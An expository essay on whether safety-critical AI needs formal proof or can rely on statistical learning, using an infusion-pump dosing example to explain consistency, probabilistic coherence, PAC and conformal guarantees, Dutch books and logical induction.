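# Formal Proof, Statistical Learning and Guarantees of Coherence in Safety-Critical AI

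## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

People who build software for aircraft, medical devices and other safety-critical systems can gain confidence in it in two broad ways. They can prove, step by step from stated axioms, that a mathematical model of the software behaves as required for every input the model allows. Or they can test the software by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. Machine learning also relies on testing, but it uses examples to produce the software too. A training algorithm fits a neural network to some examples, and developers judge the network by how often it is right on others.

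Some researchers hold that only formal proof is good enough when lives are at stake. They argue that a system that learns from examples is right on average, but nothing in its training forces its answer about a drug to be consistent with its answer about the patient who receives it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest form of this claim in *Provably safe systems*, where they call proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability). Others answer that a proof covers only what someone has formalised, that proofs scale badly, and that no formal model fully matches the world.

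The dispute is hard to follow unless its terms are defined, especially "consistent" and "coherent", which logicians, statisticians and philosophers use to mean different things. The example of an invented medical device helps to distinguish these meanings.

### An infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. This one computes its own upper limit from three pieces of information. Pharmacology gives a maximum dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight per hour. The patient record gives a weight of 60 kg. The device model gives the concentration of the drug in the syringe, 1 mg per mL. So the rate may not exceed

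$$\frac{0.1 \times 60}{1} = 6 \text{ mL per hour.}$$

Now suppose that the hospital stores weights in pounds. The same patient weighs 132 pounds, but the record holds only the number 132, and the pump's software treats it as kilograms. The computed limit becomes 13.2 mL per hour, more than twice the true one. The arithmetic is correct, as are the pharmacologist's dose and the weight the nurse typed. The error arises between the two domains, because nobody recorded the unit.

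### Deduction, induction and formal proof

An argument is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* illustrates the two classic types with Socrates. In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, as in "All men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." In an inductive argument, the premises make the conclusion only likely, as in "Most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives." The pump's calculation is deductive, but it is inductive to conclude that a pump will run without trouble tonight because it has done so for ten thousand hours.

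A deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can have false premises, and the calculation that ends in 13.2 is as valid as the one that ends in 6.

The boundary between deductive and inductive arguments is less clear than textbooks suggest, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends that philosophers drop it and ask how well the premises support the conclusion. One of its examples that matters for AI is this argument: if it has rained every day this month, then it will probably rain today; it has rained every day this month; so it will probably rain today. The conclusion is about a probability, yet it follows with certainty from the premises. Deduction can therefore yield conclusions about probability, provided that the premises already include probabilities.

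A formal proof is a finite sequence of steps, each allowed by fixed rules, that leads from stated axioms to a conclusion. One such rule, modus ponens, permits the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Because the rules refer only to the form of the sentences, a machine can check each step without relying on anyone's judgement. Finding a proof is harder, because the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length. Checking one takes little computation, and the program that does it can be short. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the verifier for Metamath, a language for computer-checked mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

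The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out a standard system of logic and shows that no deduction in it leads from true premises to a false conclusion. This property, which logicians call soundness, is a reason to trust the system's rules. Engineers also call a verifier sound if it accepts only genuine proofs.

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them by proof. The pump's three pieces of information, plus ordinary arithmetic, form a small theory, and "the rate may not exceed 6 mL per hour" is one of its theorems. A theory is consistent if it never contains both a claim and that claim's negation.

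In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. Suppose we add a second record to the theory, giving the same patient's weight as 132 kg. A patient has only one weight, so the theory now proves both that the weight is 60 kg and that it is not. To prove "500 mL per hour is safe", assume that it is not safe. The theory still contains the contradiction, so the assumption must be false, and 500 mL per hour is therefore safe. Some logicians reject this inference and use systems that block it, but it is valid in classical logic, which is the standard system. If we remove the 60 kg record and leave only the misread 132, the theory is consistent again but permits an overdose.

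### Learned predictors

A learned predictor is a function fitted to examples. For the pump, it might be a neural network trained on thousands of past infusions, which takes a patient's age, diagnosis and vital signs and returns a suggested rate. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, give the usual formal statement of what such training aims at. Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss, a number for how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which examples come. The aim is to make the expected loss small:

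$$L_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Z,\theta)], \qquad Z \sim \mu.$$

Nobody knows $\mu$, so the training algorithm minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples. For well-behaved losses and any parameters fixed in advance, this average differs from the average under $\mu$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ or less, with high probability. Theorists use further mathematics to extend this bound to the parameters that training selects. The result guarantees only the average loss, and only for cases that come from the same distribution as the examples. It no longer applies under distribution shift, for instance when a hospital trains the network on adults and then moves the pump to the children's ward.

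György and colleagues set a stricter standard beside this one, called exact learning, which looks at the worst input instead of the average. If each input $x$ has one correct answer $y_x$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_x \ell((x,y_x),\theta).$$

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, a predictor that is wrong about one patient in a million has an expected loss of 0.000001. Its worst-case loss is 1, the same as if it were wrong about every patient.

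In statistics, an estimate is "consistent" if it converges to the true value as data grow, as the share of heads does in a long run of fair coin tosses. This has nothing to do with contradiction, and two statistically consistent estimates can contradict each other with any finite amount of data. One survey may put the share of patients under 70 kg at 0.62 while a separate survey puts the share of the rest at 0.41, for a total of 1.03 instead of 1. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, think convergence is too weak to count as learning. They also require the machine to derive its own convergence from the recorded data, without assuming that the data are independent draws from one distribution. They say this departs from existing learning theory. Under the ordinary definition, the pump's network has learned something even if no such derivation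 exists.

### Specifications and safety-critical systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm, so the pump qualifies but a program that recommends films does not. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites controllers in avionics and medical devices as areas where formal methods have long been used.

A specification is the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. For the pump it could read: at every moment, the rate in mL per hour times the concentration in mg per mL is at most 0.1 times the patient's weight in kilograms. This is what computer scientists call a safety property, a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the general form as

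$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x\, \forall s\; \neg \mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

or in words: for every input $x$ and every number of steps $s$, running program $P$ on $x$ for $s$ steps produces no violation. One overdose refutes the statement. No finite list of passed tests establishes it, unless the tester knows that the list is complete.

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of the system meets its specification for every input the model allows. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out the bad event. For the pump, the invariant could be "the rate is at or below the limit". The rate starts at zero. Any step that changes the rate or the limit then compares the two and lowers the rate if necessary. A pump whose rate is at or below the limit is not overdosing. Each of these facts concerns a single state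 or a single step, so an engineer can establish it from the code, and together they cover runs of any length.

The last part assumes that the limit inside the software is the patient's limit. The proof still holds if the weight was entered in pounds, as 132. *Towards Responsible AI* makes the general point that guarantees are only as good as the model.

### Three things called coherence

In its plainest sense, coherence means that no claim in a set is the negation of another or of anything the others imply. Software fails this test if it caps the rate at 6 mL per hour on one screen and permits 10 mL per hour on the next for the same patient.

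Probabilistic coherence applies to degrees of belief, and requires them to obey the laws of probability. A claim and its negation must sum to 1. There are less obvious demands as well, such as the law of total probability. If a patient has a 0.3 chance of a bad reaction with kidney disease and 0.1 without it, and the chance of kidney disease is 0.5, then the overall chance of a reaction has to be

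$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.2.$$

A model that answers 0.35 is incoherent, even though no single sentence it wrote contradicts itself. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies this law to seven frontier language models and finds that their coherence varies by a factor of about 4.5.

Cross-domain coherence is agreement, logical or probabilistic, between claims from different subject areas or different parts of a system that bear on the same facts. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) study a closely related property, whether a language model's answers to several related questions are jointly satisfiable, meaning that some possible state of affairs would make all of them true. Answers that each look fine alone may still fail this test as a set. The failure is harder to see in the pump example, because "132" without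 a unit contradicts nothing. The contradiction appears only once somebody adds the sentence "this record is in pounds", which cannot be derived by logic alone.

Philosophers often require more of coherence than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a tradition in which the members of a coherent set also support one another, as separate testimonies in a courtroom may. Even this stronger coherence does not amount to truth. The entry records two old objections, that a system of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and have no contact with reality, and that for any coherent system there may be an equally coherent one that conflicts with it. The pump is an ordinary example of coherence without truth. A weight of 132 kg, a limit of 13.2 mL per hour and a rate of 12 mL per hour are consistent with one another, but the patient gets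 twice the permitted dose.

A system can also achieve coherence by declining to answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) notes that a model that commits to no answer can never contradict itself. On a logical reasoning benchmark, ranking models by coherence alone would put the small model Qwen2.5-3B first, although it committed to an answer on only 7.4% of the questions.

### The argument

With these terms the case for proof fits into three premises and a conclusion. Each comes with the main objection to it.

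1. Valid deduction never leads from consistent axioms to a contradiction. Against this, critics say that consistent axioms can be false of the world, so the absence of contradiction is worth less than it seems.
2. Learning from examples secures only average accuracy, on cases like those in training. György and colleagues report the reply that larger models and more training may remove the remaining errors for all practical purposes.
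3. Safety-critical use needs assurance over all cases. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, which suggests that the demand is too strict.
4. Therefore safety-critical use needs proof. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) holds instead that AI assurance has to combine deduction with inductive, statistical and other reasoning.

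The conclusion does not quite follow without a further premise, that only proof gives assurance over all cases. Kang and Kim defend such a premise, arguing that only a derivation can settle a statement about every input, because any list of examined inputs leaves others out. Exhaustive checking is not a counterexample, because a check of every state a machine can reach would count as a proof. A machine with $n$ bits of memory can have up to $2^n$ states, so nobody can carry out such a check on a machine with billions of bits.

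But Kang and Kim also define a statement as "assured" when a derivation of it is available, with no degrees of assurance. Under this definition, the step to the conclusion is true almost by definition, and the argument depends entirely on premise 3. Safety engineers commonly use the word more loosely. They write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires that the deductive steps in such a case be valid and that the inductive steps pass a probability threshold fixed beforehand. In this looser sense, a pump could be assured partly by test data, and someone who accepts all three premises can still reject the conclusion.

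Not all of those who argue most strongly for premise 2 conclude that proof is needed, either. György and colleagues want learning algorithms designed for correctness on every input, and they concede that it is very hard to verify whether a network has achieved this.

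## Why does statistical learning not guarantee consistent answers?

Premise 2 in the argument for proof was that learning from examples guarantees only average accuracy. We can check this premise against the guarantees of learning theory, because they are theorems with exact conditions and conclusions.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorists call the classic guarantee PAC, for "probably approximately correct". It goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In its simplest form, a training algorithm chooses from a finite list $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is right about every case. The algorithm receives $n$ examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and returns a rule that gets all of them right. Suppose that

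$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned rule is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases from the same distribution. Here $|H|$ is the number of rules on the list, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the risk that the examples were so unrepresentative that the returned rule has a higher error rate than $\varepsilon$.

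The proof starts with a rule whose error rate is above $\varepsilon$. Such a rule gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $n$ right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The list contains at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them gets all $n$ examples right is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Requiring this bound to be at most $\delta$ gives the formula.

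Suppose a rule for when the infusion pump should sound an alarm takes 100 bits to write down. Then $|H| = 2^{100}$ and $\ln|H|$ is about 69.3. For an error rate of 1% and a risk of 0.1%, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 6.9, and the formula gives $76.2/0.01$, or about 7,620 examples, which is very few for a list of more than $10^{30}$ rules.

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee, and it works with any trained predictor, good or bad. It replaces the predictor's single answer with a set of answers. The engineer holds back $n$ cases from training and computes a score for each, such as the distance between the network's answer and the true one. She sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Call this score $q$. For a new case $X$, the set $C(X)$ contains every answer whose score would be at most $q$, and the theorem is that the true answer $Y$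 satisfies

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The only condition is that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, apart from ties, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 999 cases and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 mL per hour and the network predicts that doctors will settle on a rate of 5, the interval runs from 4.2 to 5.8.

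Both theorems concern averages over cases from one distribution. Suppose nine in ten patients are adults, and the intervals contain the right rate for every adult but for only 90% of children. The intervals still contain the right rate for 99% of patients overall.

Both theorems also cover only one answer at a time. Suppose another network predicts the total volume over ten hours at a constant rate, and its 99% interval is 70 to 80 mL. The first interval implies a total of 42 to 58 mL, so the two cannot both be right. Such conflicts must be rare, because two answers conflict only if at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong at most 1% of the time, so they conflict at most 2% of the time. Average accuracy therefore provides some consistency, but less as the number of answers grows.

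### A hundred answers at once

If a system gives 100 independent answers, each right with probability 0.99, they are all right with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Errors are seldom independent. For errors that depend on one another in any way at all, the union bound holds: the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances,

$$P(\text{at least one error}) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k.$$

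If each of 100 answers has an error rate of 1%, the error rates sum to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. All 100 answers are right for 99% of patients if the errors all fall on the same 1%, but for no patients if each patient gets exactly one wrong answer. A developer who does not know how the errors depend on one another needs an error rate of 0.01% per answer to guarantee that all 100 are right for 99% of patients.

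A set of answers can contain errors and still be consistent. If the 100 answers are the weights of 100 unrelated patients, a wrong one contradicts none of the others. But if they are 99 hourly volumes from one patient's chart and the total for those hours, a single error makes the sum wrong. About 63% of such charts are then inconsistent, apart from the few in which errors cancel out. The more a system's answers constrain one another, the more often its errors produce contradictions.

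### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers knew of this difficulty long before modern machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* sets out an argument that Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Suppose it is rational to believe any claim with a probability of at least 0.99. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so it is rational to believe that each one will lose. Suppose also that if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction, a principle called agglomeration. Applying this principle repeatedly makes it rational to believe that all 100 tickets will lose. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, since this is certain, and combining the two beliefs gives a contradiction.

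The same thing can happen to an engineer without a learned predictor. Suppose a manufacturer knows that exactly one of 100 pumps has a faulty motor, but not which one. Because each pump is 99% likely to work, the engineer enters "pump 1 works", "pump 2 works" and so on for all 100 pumps into a theorem prover as axioms, then adds the fact about the faulty motor. The axioms are now inconsistent, even though the engineer's reasoning about each individual pump was reasonable, so the prover can derive any statement, including that 500 mL per hour is safe.

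David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 can be stated without numbers. In 1952 the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface of a textbook for its errors, and the 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections. He presumably had good reason to believe each sentence of the book and also to believe that at least one was false, but these beliefs cannot all be true.

Kyburg responded by giving up agglomeration. He held that it is irrational to believe a contradiction, but that it can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. Silva (2024) explains the appeal of this view in *The Lockean Thesis*. Twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.28, and it would be odd to believe a conjunction that is much more likely false than true. The objection is that people normally treat an inconsistency among their beliefs as a reason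 to drop one, and it is unclear why they should if inconsistency is tolerable. Kyburg might reply that inconsistency is harmless in a large set of beliefs, such as a thousand, but not in a small one, such as four.

Makinson later proposed a middle course that keeps conjunction as a "lossy" rule. In the probabilistic case, the union bound limits the loss. If two claims have error probabilities of at most 1% and 2%, their conjunction has an error probability of at most 3%. The reasoner can keep conjoining claims as long as the total stays within what the task allows.

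Other responses keep agglomeration and change the account of belief. One is to require certainty, which blocks the lottery argument but leaves very little to believe about the world. Another is to deny that odds alone, however good, can justify belief. On this view nobody should believe that ticket 17 will lose, only that it very probably will. There is no agreed solution, though Silva also reports that the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has a theory meant to keep probability, consistency and agglomeration together.

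A system could also report only probabilities and never convert them into yes-or-no claims. In the lottery, a 0.99 probability that each ticket loses is coherent with a probability of 1 that somebody wins, since 100 chances of 0.01 sum to 1. But training alone does not ensure that the reported probabilities obey the laws of probability.

### What training scores

Training minimises a loss averaged over single examples, with no term that compares one answer with another. Suppose that two networks each answer two questions about 1,000 patients: "Does the patient weigh more than 70 kg?" and "Does the patient weigh 70 kg or less?" The first network gets both questions wrong for 10 patients. The second gets one question wrong for each of 20 patients. Both make 20 errors in 2,000 answers, an average loss of 1%, but the second contradicts itself for 20 patients and the first never does. Training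 on this loss does not favour the first network. Developers can add a term that compares answers, and some researchers build learners to be coherent from the start.

A network with no errors would be consistent, but more training does not necessarily eliminate errors. György and colleagues cite a result by Guy Van den Broeck, who set the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, so that it solved a class of logic problems exactly. He then trained it further on examples of the same problems with the usual objective, predicting the next word. This training could destroy the exact solution. One reason is that the usual loss depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer, which is different from the number of wrong answers.

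Distribution shift, such as the pump's move to the children's ward, removes even the guarantee on average error. If 1% of the patients in training were children, and the network is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else, its error rate rises from 1% to 100% after the move.

Experiments show the same effect in less contrived settings. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on small logic puzzles, in which it had to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and if-then rules. They generated random puzzles by two methods, each covering the whole range. A network with near-perfect accuracy on puzzles from one method was less accurate on puzzles from the other. György and colleagues trained a model on similar puzzles but had it write out each step of the deduction. It then scored 99.9% on puzzles from the method not used in training. This large improvement suggests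 that shift does less damage when a network learns the steps of a procedure instead of a shortcut to the answer. Still, even at 99.9% accuracy, 100 independent answers would all be right only about 90% of the time.

### The case for exact learning

György and colleagues call for exact learning, which means being correct on every input. They support this call with theorems about the gap between exact learning and good average performance.

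Two rules for classifying 100-bit inputs may differ on only one input. For example, one rule might answer "no" to everything, while the other answers "yes" only when every bit is zero. Random examples can't distinguish these rules unless they include the all-zeros input, which practically never happens because there are about $10^{30}$ possible inputs. A learner that always answers "no" is therefore right on almost every input, but may still be wrong on the one that matters. More generally, if two candidate rules disagree on a fraction $p$ of random cases, any learner that sees fewer than $1/(2p)$ examples will, for at least one of the two rules, fail to identify it with probability at least 1/4.

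Even ordinary rules can be hard to tell apart. One alarm might sound when the pump's rate reaches the limit, and another only when the rate exceeds it. If the rate and the limit are random 32-bit numbers, the rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability $2^{-32}$. Telling the rules apart reliably takes at least $2^{31}$ random examples, or about two billion.

György and colleagues show that many standard networks cannot favour the right rule, because their training treats the labels "yes" and "no" alike and treats all input positions alike. Swapping the two numbers and reversing every answer turns "the rate reaches the limit" into "the rate exceeds the limit", so a learner unaffected by both changes cannot favour either rule.

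These theorems are about random examples, and a teacher who chooses the examples can use far fewer. György and colleagues prove that for any rule of this kind on $d$ bits, one standard learner can recover the rule exactly from some set of at most $2d+2$ examples. For the alarm, $d$ is 64, so 130 well-chosen examples can replace two billion random ones. But the teacher must already know the rule, and an engineer who knows the rule can simply program it. György and colleagues still want learning because people state problems in ordinary language, which no one has managed to reduce to rules. They argue that putting a learned translator in front of a symbolic reasoner is not a complete solution, since the translator would also have to be flawless. They cite a 2025 system that translated mathematics into formal language correctly 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on others.

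The argument is also limited to tasks where rules fix the right answer for each input, as the pump's dose limit does. György and colleagues concede that for tasks such as recognising images, where only data define the answer, nobody can expect correctness on inputs from every source. Much of what a doctor would want from a learned predictor, such as a forecast of how a patient will respond, also depends on data in this way. Exact learning would guarantee consistency, but it demands more than consistency requires, because a predictor can be wrong about some inputs without contradicting itself.

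### Convergence without a derivation

Kim and Kang object to the statistical guarantees themselves. Let $\Pi_t$ be the probability that a machine assigns at time $t$ to some event, such as a bad reaction to a drug, and let $P$ be the true probability. Their Truth Condition is that $\Pi_t$ converges to $P$ as $t$ grows, which is statistical consistency. Their Assurance Condition is that the machine assigns probability 1 to its own convergence:

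$$\Pi\Big(\lim_{t\to\infty}|\Pi_t - P| = 0\Big) = 1.$$

In their view, only a formal proof that the machine converges, derived from the axioms of arithmetic, definitions and the recorded data, can justify this certainty, because no finite number of checks can settle a statement about all future times. A machine that converges without such a proof "remains a lucky guesser".

Kim and Kang rule out any proof that assumes the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), as the PAC theorem does. No finite record can prove that assumption, because conditions on a ward could still change tomorrow after ten thousand quiet hours.

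They go further and call the assumption circular when the target is a true probability. Their proof links three statements: (A) the samples of the true probability are i.i.d., (B) the target is PAC learnable, and (C) the machine can compute its own error rate. They argue that A implies B, B implies C, and C is equivalent to A. The guarantee would then only restate the i.i.d. assumption.

The step from B to C does not hold under the usual definition of PAC learning. Kim and Kang write that a PAC-learnable target has a computable error "by definition", but the definition requires only that the error be at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof of the PAC bound above does not compute the error of the returned rule, and nobody could compute it without knowing the distribution. Similarly, we cannot infer from the assumption that a coin's tosses are i.i.d. whether heads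 has probability 0.3 or 0.5. We learn that from the tosses, so the conclusion was not already among the premises.

Kim and Kang have a stronger case when the probability may change, as the risk of a drug reaction might when a hospital changes its supplier. Assuming identical distribution then means assuming that the risk is stable, which is part of what the hospital wants to find out. The assumption is unproved and possibly false, but relying on it does not make the argument circular.

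Kim and Kang's example of assured learning shows how demanding the Assurance Condition is. They imagine a record of every sentence that some group of people has used up to a given date. The probability of a sentence is its share of that record, so a machine that holds the whole record can derive that probability by counting. Kim and Kang acknowledge that no real machine has such a record. They also leave open how to define the probability of a sentence that nobody has used yet, and a medical predictor faces a similar problem with every new patient.

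Deductions about the world, like statistical guarantees, rest on unproved premises. Kim and Kang accept that any derivation about an empirical quantity needs some premise about the world, and their framework takes the record as given, whether or not it is correct. The proof that the pump never exceeds its limit likewise assumes that the weight is in kilograms and that the motor turns as commanded, neither of which follows from arithmetic. The PAC bound is also a theorem, and someone could write out its proof for a machine to check. Proof and learning differ in what they guarantee when their premises are true. If the premises of the pump's proof are true, every infusion stays within the limit. If the premises of the PAC bound are true, then probably all but a small fraction of the answers are right, but the bound does not establish which ones are wrong or whether they contradict the rest.

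Doubts about premises add up in a proof, just as errors do in a list of answers. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so by the union bound, its chance of being false is at most the sum of the premises' chances. If the dose, the weight and the concentration each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the computed limit of 6 mL per hour has at most a 0.3% chance of being wrong. With 100 premises that are each 99% certain, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing about the conclusion, even if a machine has checked every step.

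## Can a learned system be made coherent, and how coherent are current models?

The usual training loss scores answers one at a time, so it does not push a network towards answers that are consistent with one another. A system that learns from examples can still be coherent, as a small table of patient counts shows. It is harder to get the same coherence from a system that answers as many kinds of question as a language model does.

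### The Dutch book argument

The traditional argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is based on betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". Suppose a woman treats her degree of belief in a claim as a fair price, in dollars, for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. In the encyclopedia's example, she believes both a claim and its negation to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells her both bets for $1.02. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets $1 back and loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her two degrees of belief summed to 0.98, the bookmaker would buy both bets from her instead, and she would again lose two cents.

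The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities assigned to any finite collection of claims are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. One half of the proof shows that coherent probabilities rule out a Dutch book. If the prices all come from one probability distribution, every bet has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. Every combination of bets then also has an expected gain of zero, so none can win in every possible case.

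Incoherence can matter even if the woman refuses to bet, and even in an infusion pump, which never bets. The philosopher David Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, treats incoherence as a fault in the beliefs themselves, which the bets only expose. It is a logical fault to believe P and reject "P or Q", and he thinks that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" is much the same fault. Incoherence can also do harm without any bets. Suppose one part of a pump sounds an alarm when the probability of a bad reaction exceeds 0.5, while another raises the infusion rate when the probability of no reaction exceeds 0.5. If the predictor returns 0.51 for both, the pump sounds the alarm and raises the rate for the same patient.

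### One distribution for every answer

A system avoids Dutch books if it computes all its answers from a single probability distribution. Suppose a hospital uses its records of 200 patients to count how many had kidney disease and how many reacted badly to a drug.

| | Bad reaction | No reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 30 (0.15) | 70 (0.35) |
| No kidney disease | 10 (0.05) | 90 (0.45) |

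The system answers every question by adding up cells. The probability of a reaction is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, and the probability of a reaction given kidney disease is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. A claim and its negation divide the four cells between them, so their probabilities always sum to 1. In general, if $\pi(\omega)$ is the probability of the cell $\omega$, the answer for an event $E$ is

$$P(E) = \sum_{\omega \in E} \pi(\omega),$$

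and answers of this form obey the laws of probability whatever numbers the cells hold. New patients change the numbers but cannot make the answers incoherent. The table is a learned system, because its contents come entirely from examples, and it is coherent by construction.

It may still be wrong, because the 200 patients may be unlike the next 200. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent.

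The other problem is size. A table for 100 yes-or-no facts needs $2^{100}$ cells. Statisticians can often store such a distribution compactly by recording how each fact depends on a few others, but exact answers may still be out of reach. Even for 100 independent tosses of a fair coin, it can be hard to compute the probability that a long logical formula about the tosses is true. This probability is above zero exactly when some combination of heads and tails makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, for which no known algorithm is fast on every formula. Approximate answers take less computation, but a system that approximates a claim and its negation separately can assign a probability of 0.51 to both.

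Looking for incoherence from the outside can be just as hard. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch books and decision theory: an introduction* sketches a proof. In it, a bookmaker offers a bet on each of $n$ clauses, where each clause states that three particular facts hold together. Each bet costs one dollar and pays $n+1$ dollars if its clause is true. Someone who buys every bet profits if at least one clause is true and loses all $n$ dollars if none is. Her profit is certain only if every possible state of affairs makes some clause true, and deciding whether that holds is as hard as satisfiability.

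A language model also defines a single probability distribution, but over text. After any opening, its probabilities for all possible continuations sum to 1. The laws of probability allow "yes" to be 90% likely as the next word after a question and also 90% likely after the opposite question, because these are different events. Coherent probabilities for text therefore do not guarantee coherent probabilities for facts about the patients the text describes.

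### Logical induction

Coherence is harder still for claims of logic and mathematics. For example, the axioms determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A fully coherent reasoner must therefore give the claim that it is a 7 a probability of exactly 1 or 0 before doing any calculation, which nobody with limited time can do for all such claims.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the requirement that no Dutch book exist with one that a computer can meet. Roughly, the new requirement is that no efficient method of betting can make unlimited gains at limited risk.

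On each day $n$, their reasoner gives each sentence $\phi$ a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a separate process proves theorems from the axioms and adds them to a published list.

A trader is a program that reads the prices up to today and places orders to buy or sell shares. Its running time on day $n$ must be bounded by a polynomial in $n$. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". This sentence is true when its price is below 50 cents, which makes it worth buying, and false otherwise, which makes it worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, but one that changes its orders gradually must pass through a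 price at which it does neither.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on day $n$ under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published by then true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never drops below some fixed floor under any of these assignments, yet can rise without limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Once "1+1=2" appears on the list of theorems, every share is worth $1. The trader has risked only what it spent before that day, and it gains another 50 cents each day from then on.

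A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies this criterion. Each day, it limits how much each of a growing number of traders can lose, combines them into one trader, and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

Coherence follows from the criterion. The price of each sentence must settle, since a trader could otherwise profit forever by buying low and selling high. Suppose $\phi$ and $\psi$ cannot both be true, but the price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" settles at 0.1 less than the sum of their separate prices. A trader waits until the prices are steady and the theorem that rules out both is on the list. Then every day it buys a share in "$\phi$ or $\psi$" and sells one share in each of $\phi$ and $\psi$. The payouts cancel whether $\phi$, $\psi$ or neither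 is true, so the trader gains about ten cents a day at no risk. The criterion forbids this, so in the limit the price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" must equal the sum of the prices of $\phi$ and $\psi$.

Some coherence appears earlier. Suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2. For each input $n$, three sentences each state one possible result. The sum of their prices on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the program would take far longer than $n$ days to finish.

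None of this guarantees anything about a particular day. Somebody could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because changes on finitely many days do not affect whether it does. Nor can any program calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could compute, for each theorem and each level below 1, such as 0.99, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays above that level. A computer could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's price against the deadlines. A price that was still too low after a deadline would show that no proof exists. But no computer can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that includes arithmetic.

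Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Still, it shows that a process that learns from patterns can become coherent about all of arithmetic, given unlimited time. The algorithm combines learning with deduction, because it needs a steady supply of proved theorems. A hospital would also need to know whether the answers are coherent today, which a result about unlimited time does not establish.

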